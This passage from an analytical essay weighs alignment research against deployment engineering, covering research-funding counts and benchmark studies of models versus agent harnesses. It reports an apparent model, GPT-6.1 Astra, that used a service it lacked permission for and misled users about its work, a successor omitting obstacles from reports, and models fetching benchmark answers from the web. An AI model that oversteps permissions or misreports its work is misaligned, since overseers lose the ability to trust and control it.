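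Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's safety tests, to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Part of the reason is statistical. Even 300 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 percent. Real work also varies more than any set of tests.

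OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release at the end of September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorisation" or for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*).

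The failure was closely related to the improvement. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not give up easily at an obstacle. During one task it tried to use a tool or service it lacked permission for. It was also more likely to mislead people about what it had or hadn't done. A refund agent with the same habits might treat the gate's refusal as an obstacle, look for another tool that could issue the payment, and then tell the customer that her refund was on its way. The gate could block the payment, but if it checked only changes to bookings, it would not catch the false message. The airline would also need to compare what the agent told customers with what it had done.

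This is strong evidence that alignment can be a condition of having a product. OpenAI had a more capable model and plenty of commercial reasons to release it, and it already ran monitoring and other safeguards around its models. It still decided that the model was not good enough. OpenAI may also have feared the embarrassment of another incident, since its agents had recently entered several outside websites without authorisation. But even then, the company was apparently unwilling to rely on the surrounding software to prevent one.

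Other statements by OpenAI support the engineers' side. In its August account of preparing for Astra, OpenAI said that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company was judging its own safeguards, but if it is right, better software around the same models would have been enough. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, a clearly system-level measure.

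OpenAI did not abandon the 6.1 generation altogether. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, which says it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. One of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 therefore persisted in some form. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It evidently wanted a certain standard of behaviour from the model and then used software to deal with some of the remaining problems.

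According to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger suspects that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if they behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

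### Defending the model and defending the research

Supporters of alignment research often move from "the model has to be good" to "alignment research deserves its funding". The step between the two needs its own evidence. Let Q be the model's quality, Y the result a company wants, and N its spending on some kind of alignment research. The gain from the next unit of N is then

(gain in Q from one more unit of N) × (gain in Y from one more unit of Q).

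The importance of good models affects only the second factor, which is how much depends on the model. If the first factor is zero, the product of the two is zero, however large the second is.

InstructGPT shows that the first factor was once very large for post-training. It is probably still substantial when a model fails as GPT-6.1 Astra did, since training that kept the model within its permissions might have saved the release. The argument also supports some narrower safety research. Tests for misleading reports don't improve a model directly, but without them OpenAI might not have known it had a problem to fix.

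This argument gives much less support to long-range safety theory. For example, some researchers study mathematically whether a system far more capable than any today would accept being switched off. That work may be well worth doing, but it won't improve an airline's refund agent in the next few years. People who fund it generally want to reduce the risk of catastrophe rather than improve products. They have to show that the research would reduce that risk, and the commercial success of post-training doesn't show this.

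They can reasonably reply that research that looks remote may turn out to be as useful as training from human feedback. Researchers first developed that method on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and Ouyang and colleagues cite work of that kind from 2017. It would have been hard to guess then that the method would help turn a language model into a commercial assistant five years later. This is a fair argument for funding a range of projects, but it relies on a success picked with hindsight, and the early researchers were already training programs and measuring what they did. The example is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of theory that nobody can yet test.

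Even if a good enough model has to come first, a company may already be spending enough on alignment. Suppose it spends 80 on alignment and 20 on engineering, and both exponents in the earlier formula, Y = AᵃEᵇ, are 0.5. Without alignment it would get nothing, but the next unit of money would add about four times as much if it went to engineering. If engineering can't help until the model reaches a minimum level of reliability, that is a good reason to spend on the model until it gets there, but not to keep favouring it afterwards.

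The two arguments for putting the model first also lead to different conclusions about engineering. If better models make harnesses unnecessary, companies should spend less on harnesses as models improve, but if a harness is useful only once the model is good, they should spend more. Which argument is right depends on the part of the harness. Code that imitates reasoning loses its value as models improve. Access to company systems becomes more valuable because a more capable agent can do more with it, and permission controls become more valuable because that agent can also do more damage.

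An airline doesn't train the model it uses, so the argument about research budgets matters little to it. It can wait for a developer to improve a model and then pay to switch. In the meantime, it would do better to spend its engineering money on connecting an AI agent to the booking system and deciding what the agent may change than on elaborate instructions for how it should reason.

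## How money, people and research are divided

Many people who work on AI safety think alignment has always been short of money and staff, because AI companies spend nearly everything on making models more capable. This view is partly testable with counts of papers, people, money and computing power. The same counts are relevant to the claim that companies neglect deployment engineering, although that work is much harder to count.

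### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known complaint that AI safety gets too little research and funding is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern neural networks, wrote it with 23 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

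They argue that a model may end up pursuing a goal nobody chose, because the reward used to train it usually captures only part of what its developers want and the training data never covers every situation. If the model could also hack computers and manipulate people, it might permanently escape its owner's control. They think bigger models alone won't solve this, since some kinds of robustness improve as models grow but others stay the same or get worse. They want researchers to start preparing before anyone knows how fast AI will advance, because preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late.

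The most relevant part of the argument for the question of over-investment is the authors' point that few people have worked on many of these problems, so more research may well make progress. This claim about what additional money would achieve is plausible, since the first discoveries in a neglected field are often the easiest. But the authors also say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. If the problems are that hard, extra money may achieve little. The authors justify the figure of one third by the stakes and do not derive it. High stakes make success more valuable, but they don't show how much more a budget of 30 percent would achieve than one of 10 percent.

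The proposed third would also pay for much more than alignment. Besides research on honesty, robustness and how models work internally, it would fund assessing risks in society and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence campaigns. The email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as a defence against phishing would probably qualify. A company could therefore move towards the target by paying for some of the system-level work that critics of alignment want.

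In most versions of this view, the money for safety would come out of capability research. The economist Li Gan models this choice mathematically in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, which start with 50, 5 and 45 percent, so any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capability research delays better models. In the worked example, however, halving capability research's share slows it by only about 29 percent, because the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power it uses.

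Taking computing power from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. In a scenario that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that moving some of that computing power to safety work early lowers the chance to 51 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

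Gan stresses that these numbers follow from people's judgements about risk and are not estimates of the real probability. The model also assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces later danger, which a sceptic would doubt. Someone who accepts these assumptions has good reason to want more than 5 percent for safety, but no reason to take it from deployment engineering, which is not in the model. Deployment work such as building access controls for an airline's refund agent requires engineers much more than chips.

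### What companies publish

The most detailed evidence for the critics is a count of research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then had a language model judge whether each match was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, about one in eight, which the model sorted into eight categories.

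Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. On this measure, safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both grew quickly. Most of the testing concerned models before release. When the researchers used two language models to classify the testing papers, only 15 to 35 percent were classified as dealing substantively with systems in use, although many papers remained unclassified. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias, and the companies published very little on the safety of agents.

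Strauss and colleagues also searched the full collection for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. About 4 percent of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6 percent of the universities'. The companies had the equivalent of 24 papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, but only 9 on medicine, 8 on misinformation and 6 on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behaviour papers, from companies or universities, dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, which screen a model's inputs and outputs.

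This pattern fits the complaint that safety researchers study models and neglect their surroundings. It is much weaker evidence about investment in engineering, because the 4 percent classifies papers by subject and does not measure engineering work. A paper on a gate that stops an airline's agent from paying improper refunds would count only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "financial" or "hallucinations". Many of the papers that matched were not about safety, including about three-quarters of the medical ones. So it would be a mistake to compare the 4 percent with alignment's share as if they were parts of one budget.

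The alignment category is also broad. Its definition includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it covers much of the post-training that companies do for commercial reasons. However, the database omits the best-known example, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, as Strauss and colleagues note. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's papers in the database combined, so the citation totals greatly understate the influence of alignment research.

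The larger difficulty is that companies do a lot of engineering they never write papers about. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation and monitoring as widely deployed but hardly researched. They also left out the system cards that companies publish with their models. They mainly recommend that companies give outside researchers access to records from deployed systems, such as logs and incident reports. Companies could do this without taking much from their alignment teams.

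*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates safety's share of company publications. Lennart Finke worries that companies do too little safety research, and says he thinks its share should be very high. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. He had a language model estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

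A reader of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, so at least part of the fall may come from his method. Another reader argued that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models but are more willing to publish safety work. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the reader said that they seldom do. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI, supports the general point, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest models.

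Both counts overstate safety's share of companies' work, because companies publish little about their capability research or deployment engineering. The counts are therefore poor evidence that the industry has over-invested in alignment or neglected engineering.

### People and grants

Headcounts give more support to the view that alignment is under-resourced. The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* lists about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025 and about 500 people working on AI governance. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus for its initial public offering.

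But the figure of 1,100 covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. The same page cites an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at large AI companies and universities. Anthropic's total of 5,300 employees includes everyone from model trainers to salespeople, and does not separate those who work on alignment from those who help customers use models.

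Deployment staff are even harder to count, because many don't work for AI companies. For example, an airline's own engineers would connect a refund agent to its booking system. Customer numbers give a rough idea of how many such engineers there may be. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. If each customer had one engineer working on deployment, there would be more than ten times as many of these engineers as people employed by the specialist safety organisations. One engineer each is a guess, but probably a low one for organisations that spend so much.

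Grants for alignment are small too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created to pay for independent research. The fund totals more than £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, and OpenAI calls it one of the largest of its kind. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express also reports, so the whole fund would cover about 18 hours of that spending.

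The gap with capital spending is even wider. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. That is about 20,000 times the size of the Alignment Project fund. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's own long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

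These sums are overwhelmingly for computing infrastructure, not the software infrastructure that the critics want, and they don't measure research on models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Some of the cost of safety does not appear as spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus, and OpenAI gave up the revenue it would have earned from GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that spent nothing on alignment research but held back every unreliable model would look careless in these figures, even though its caution might cost it billions.

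### Computing power promised and delivered

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team responsible never received anything close to this. One source told the magazine that OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

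The New Yorker's investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) found that the team had received 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. This matches the slowest of the schedules that Fortune's source described, so OpenAI could have delivered very little in the first year without strictly breaking its promise. But it dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three years still to run. OpenAI may have used computing power for alignment elsewhere in the company, but the team to which it had promised the 20 percent no longer existed.

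The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of its supply three years later.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni (2026) in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Anthropic called this conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and where the computing power goes.

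News reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven work of every kind. The 6 percent figure is not in dispute, though it covers a single week and Anthropic classified the work itself.

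If half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending went on research, 6 percent of that half would still come to about $270 million in six months, more than seven times the Alignment Project fund. The true figure could be well above or below this. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But the calculation suggests that counting only grants and charities would miss most alignment funding.

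### How the definition changes the share

Anthropic's 6 percent is roughly alignment in the narrow sense, although it may include other safety work. The wide sense also includes all of post-training, and how much that adds depends on how expensive post-training is.

Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of research computing for safety and divides the other 94 between pretraining (the first large training run) and post-training. If it uses r units for post-training for every unit of pretraining, alignment in the wide sense receives 6 + 94r/(1 + r) units. The first two rows of the table take r from InstructGPT and DeepSeek's V3.2, and the third uses a hypothetical value.

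| Post-training as a share of pretraining | Alignment, narrow sense | Alignment, wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (about the level of InstructGPT) | 6 percent | 8 percent |
| 10 percent (the lower bound for DeepSeek V3.2) | 6 percent | 15 percent |
| 100 percent (hypothetical) | 6 percent | 53 percent |

The calculation mixes figures from different companies and leaves out the many experiments that are neither pretraining nor post-training. It still shows that the definition hardly mattered when post-training used little computing, and that the gap between the estimates has widened as post-training has grown. At a company in the bottom row, alignment receives either 6 percent of research computing or more than half of it, depending on the definition.

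Neither share shows whether the spending is too high. The table also can't show how alignment compares with deployment engineering, because a breakdown of computing power includes almost none of engineers' time.

### Whether the resources could move

The critics' case for spending less on alignment also depends on what the resources it uses could do elsewhere. Computing power is the easiest to move. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its supply as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. But deployment engineering needs little computing power, so if Anthropic closed its alignment projects, the freed chips would mostly go to training more capable models or serving more customers.

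Under the main assumptions of Gan's model, once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of all computing power, moving some of it to safety sacrifices less than taking the same amount from serving customers. This holds even if customers could use all the computing power that capability research will eventually free. In one leading AI company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of computing spending is for something other than serving paying customers. Some of that 73 percent is not capability research, so the company may be closer to the threshold than the figure suggests.

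According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. This suggests that resources taken from safety research would more likely go to model development than to deployment engineering.

Philanthropic and public money is much less flexible. The Alignment Project typically gives £50,000 to £1 million to projects in subjects such as computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science. Backers of such a fund want to reduce the risks from misaligned AI. If they lost confidence in it, they might pay for other research on those risks, or for something unrelated to AI. They would be unlikely to pay for deployment work such as helping an airline process refunds, which the airline already has a commercial reason to fund.

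Some people could move from alignment to deployment work more easily than others. Someone who builds tests to detect deception in models could probably build tests for an AI agent that handles refunds, and Anthropic has transferred engineers to security work. A complexity theorist would find the change much harder. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its announcement, saying that its own researchers are best placed to do alignment work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers may be better at conceptual and theoretical work.

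The people who could most easily switch to deployment engineering are therefore those already working closest to products. They build evaluations, improve post-training and watch for misbehaviour in models that customers use. This is also the alignment work that helps deployment the most, and deployment engineers already use some of it, so moving these people would achieve less than a critic might hope. It could still be worthwhile if a company had plenty of evaluators but no decent access controls.

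### Why research gathers on models

Published research seems to favour models over the systems around them, and access to data is probably the simplest explanation. A university researcher can query a model and finish a paper within months, but she would need an airline's logs to study how its refund agent behaves with real passengers. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep such logs private, partly because evidence of bias, leaks of private data or manipulation could lead to lawsuits.

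Their own figures suggest that access matters more than commercial motives. Universities have no chatbot business to protect, yet only 6 percent of their papers dealt with the high-stakes subjects, compared with 4 percent of the companies' papers. If companies avoided these subjects mainly to protect their sales, the difference would probably be bigger. It is also possible that companies are unwilling to publish on these subjects and universities lack the access to study them.

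The pressure to produce visible results may also affect which problems researchers work on. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by an alignment researcher, describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for another field. Bob chooses an easier problem and soon has results, so his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

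The essay assumes that this has already happened but offers no data, so it is best read as a hypothesis. If it is true, it weakens the case for simply spending more on alignment, because new money would produce more Bobs. The same selection could discourage published work on deployment, because a rollback system that runs for three years without incident is very useful to an airline but doesn't make an interesting paper.

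Prestige is harder to measure. Company papers in the Strauss database received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and work on alignment and testing accounts for much of the companies' influence in safety. Companies kept their advantage when Strauss and colleagues accounted for the subject of each paper, and the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent were about 4.5 times as high for a company paper. The companies' lead may therefore come from their fame rather than from the prestige of alignment research.

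Commercial incentives encourage some alignment research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But businesses also want agents that work with their booking systems, so AI companies have a commercial reason to invest in engineering too. The profit motive may explain what these companies publish better than what they fund, because a paper on alignment is good publicity, while a detailed account of a successful harness would help competitors.

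The same incentives can affect what alignment research achieves. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* explains that people tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them, and that AI companies sometimes tolerate this. A company could spend heavily on post-training and count it all as alignment, even though some of that spending made its model less honest.

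Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about human extinction. They argue that people with this concern see the model itself as the danger, because it might one day act on its own, and so neglect the harm that AI products already do. They trace the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others to AI companies, and eventually to university research centres. This history is plausible, but they do not test whether people who worry about extinction are more likely to choose work on models.

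Bengio, Hinton and colleagues are a partial counterexample. They take the risk of extinction seriously, yet they ask for incident reporting, outside audits and defences against misuse as well as alignment research. They do give one reason for putting models first, which is that more capable systems will eventually be able to get around the defences people build. If they are right, how such a system is trained to behave could matter more than any external defence. That would justify some concentration on models among people trying to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be a poor reason for an airline to do without external defences today.

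## How much agent performance depends on the model and how much on the software around it

Research may concentrate on models because they are easier to study, but this does little harm if an agent's performance comes mostly from its model. People who build agents have argued about whether it does, usually citing their own products as evidence. Several research groups measured this in 2026, and their main results conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance between harnesses, the software around the model, was almost eight times the variance between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that switching between three popular harnesses changed about as many results as running one of them twice. Both findings are credible because the two teams tested different kinds of models and harnesses.

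### A grid of models and harnesses

A leaderboard can't show how much the model matters, because each score comes from one model in one harness, the software around the model. If one airline's refund agent handles 70 percent of requests correctly and another's handles 60 percent, the better agent may have a better model, a better harness or better luck. To separate these explanations, researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks and put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each harness, so that they can vary one while holding the other fixed.

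Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score y of model m in harness h on a particular run as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is how far the model's average is above or below μ, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction, γₘₕ, is how much better or worse the pairing does on average than μ + αₘ + βₕ. The last term, ε, is how far the run's score is from the pairing's average. If every pairing has the same number of runs, the squares of these four departures, summed over all runs, add up to the total squared deviation of the scores from μ, so each departure accounts for a share of that total.

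The combination of model and harness can affect performance even when neither has an effect on average. Suppose model A scores 80 in harness X and 60 in harness Y, while model B scores 60 in X and 80 in Y. Both models and both harnesses average 70, so neither the model nor the harness explains any of the variation in scores by itself. An airline that chose the wrong pairing would still score 20 points lower than it could have.

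The shares of variance also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers tested. If the models are nearly identical, the model's share will be tiny, and the same is true of the harnesses. The shares therefore can't by themselves show where money would do the most good.

### Similar models in better and better harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. They borrow their reasoning from control theory. A model receives only the text that the harness selects, and it retains nothing between steps except what the harness includes in its next input. If a tool fails, the harness determines whether and how soon the error reaches the model. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but by this reasoning it can't make up for a harness that never reports them.

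The study tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software, with automatic tests to check the agent's fixes. It ran each pairing of model and harness (the software around the model) twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness described its tools at length and did not compress long histories, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved harness selected relevant context, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failures. The full harness also ran checks at each step, detected repeated actions and could roll back to earlier states. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

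| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and each of the other models' scores by 8.5, while changing the model with the harness held fixed moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

GLM-5.1's three scores average 58.17 and differ from that average by −5.67, −1.67 and 7.33. The squares of these differences are about 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, so the model's variance between harnesses is their average, 29.6. Averaged over the three models, the variance between harnesses is 18.5. The variance between models, averaged over the three harnesses, is 2.4, which gives the ratio of almost eight. If we split the variance of the nine scores as Wang and colleagues do, about 88 percent comes from the harness, 3 percent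 from the model and 9 percent from the interaction between them.

However, the study's design favours this result. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between them was bound to be small. They also deliberately made one harness bare. They acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal and that their definition of "comparable" models is informal. That loose definition makes the thesis hard to refute, because if models matter more in some other test, a defender can say the models weren't comparable.

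Moving from the improved harness to the full one still added 1.5 to 9.0 points, so the bare harness does not account for the whole effect. The changes in the models' ranking are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but several depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

They also conclude that "research incentives are also distorted", because investment goes to models while harnesses receive proportionally less attention despite causing more of the variance. But they don't measure investment in either, and variance isn't the same as return. If three models were equally good, there would be no variance between them, even if each had cost a billion dollars and none of the tasks were possible without one. Cost is a better argument for their conclusion. A team of six set up all the harnesses, so gaining 8.5 to 13 points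 over the minimal one was probably cheap.

### The rerun as a yardstick

In most earlier comparisons, researchers ran each pairing of model and harness only once. But scores from ten unchanged runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as 6 points, so a 5-point lead for one harness may be luck. Liu and Han therefore judged differences in score against the variation between reruns.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode have specialised tools for reading and editing files, and both shorten the conversation when it grows too long. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. Claude Code adds about 16,600 tokens (pieces of text) of instructions and tool descriptions to every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also cut off internet access, because in early trials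 with two families of models, the models had fetched the published fix from the web in 71 percent of attempts.

No harness was best for every model. On a large set of ordinary tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, averaged over four models, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model passed 10 to 15 and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 36 to 38, depending on the harness and the run. Choosing a better model could therefore more than double the number of hard tasks solved.

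Liu and Han also counted how many of the hard tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. At the median, 13 percent changed after a rerun, 13 percent after switching the harness, and 26 percent after switching the model. Agents edited mostly the same files after a harness switch as after a rerun.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results show how easily a single run can mislead. The model scored almost the same in all three harnesses on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who saw only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

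Two exceptions were larger. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set, probably because the model sometimes hit the limit on the length of a single response and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the gain could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks over two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

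In the paper's tests, the harnesses often differed more in cost than in success. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 hard tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8 percent more than the cheapest. Short instructions don't guarantee a low cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the lighter harness, than in Claude Code, and took 141 steps compared with 104.

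With only 45 tasks, the study would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time, so it can't exclude moderate harness effects on the hardest work. An OpenAI audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that has memorized a fix depends less on a good harness. Liu and Han did get similar results on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, but with only one model.

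### Pairings that go badly wrong

Other comparisons found much larger harness effects. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four harnesses on the same 45 hard tasks as Liu and Han, with four runs of each pairing. Kimi K2.7 solved 10.6 percent of the tasks in Codex CLI and 48.9 percent in OpenCode. MiniMax M3 ranged from 30.6 to 62.8 percent across harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview stayed between 31 and 36 percent.

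These results are consistent with Liu and Han's. The one pairing that both studies tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, solved 22 percent of the tasks in one and 24 percent in the other. The large gaps come mainly from combinations that Liu and Han didn't test, such as Kimi in Codex CLI. A poor result from one pairing doesn't mean that either the model or the harness is bad. On LOCA-Bench, a test of long tasks with a lot of information to track, Codex CLI was the best harness for every model. MiniMax scored 87 percent in it and no more than 24 percent in any other.

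*When Agents Fail* also distinguishes between finishing a run properly and doing the task well. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, Kimi finished every run properly in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it finished 88 percent of its runs properly and scored 70. A company that monitored only crashes would therefore choose Codex CLI, despite its much lower score. The researchers found some runs in Codex CLI, and many in Pi CLI, another low-scoring harness, in which Kimi planned an action and then failed to take it. But those runs scored only slightly worse than the rest, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

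*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks, with one run per combination. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. In Goose, Qwen kept trying to use a file-reading tool that did not exist, while other models read the files through the command line. The failure can be attributed to Qwen for not adapting or to Goose for lacking an obvious tool, and a developer could fix it by changing either one.

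Models with higher average scores in *Harness-Bench* generally varied less between harnesses, which supports the idea that better models need less help, at least when partial success counts. The share of tasks completed in full varied more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its full-completion rate still differed by about 9 points between harnesses, and GLM-5.3's differed by 13.5 points. An airline that needs the refund paid, the record updated and the customer informed would care more about the full-completion rate than about the average score.

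In medicine, Wang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the model. They ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 tasks, including clinical calculations and resolving insurance denials. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance in scores, the harness for 12 percent, the interaction between the two for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. On two kinds of task, the harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer. When it delivered one in every harness, the scores were usually within 6 points of each other.

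They also built a harness and removed one part at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on web tasks fell from 44 percent to about 5 percent, because the history outgrew the available space in nearly every attempt. Removing the summaries made no real difference on clinical calculations, which rarely filled the space. On web tasks, removing the planning tool hurt GPT-OSS-120B but not Qwen.

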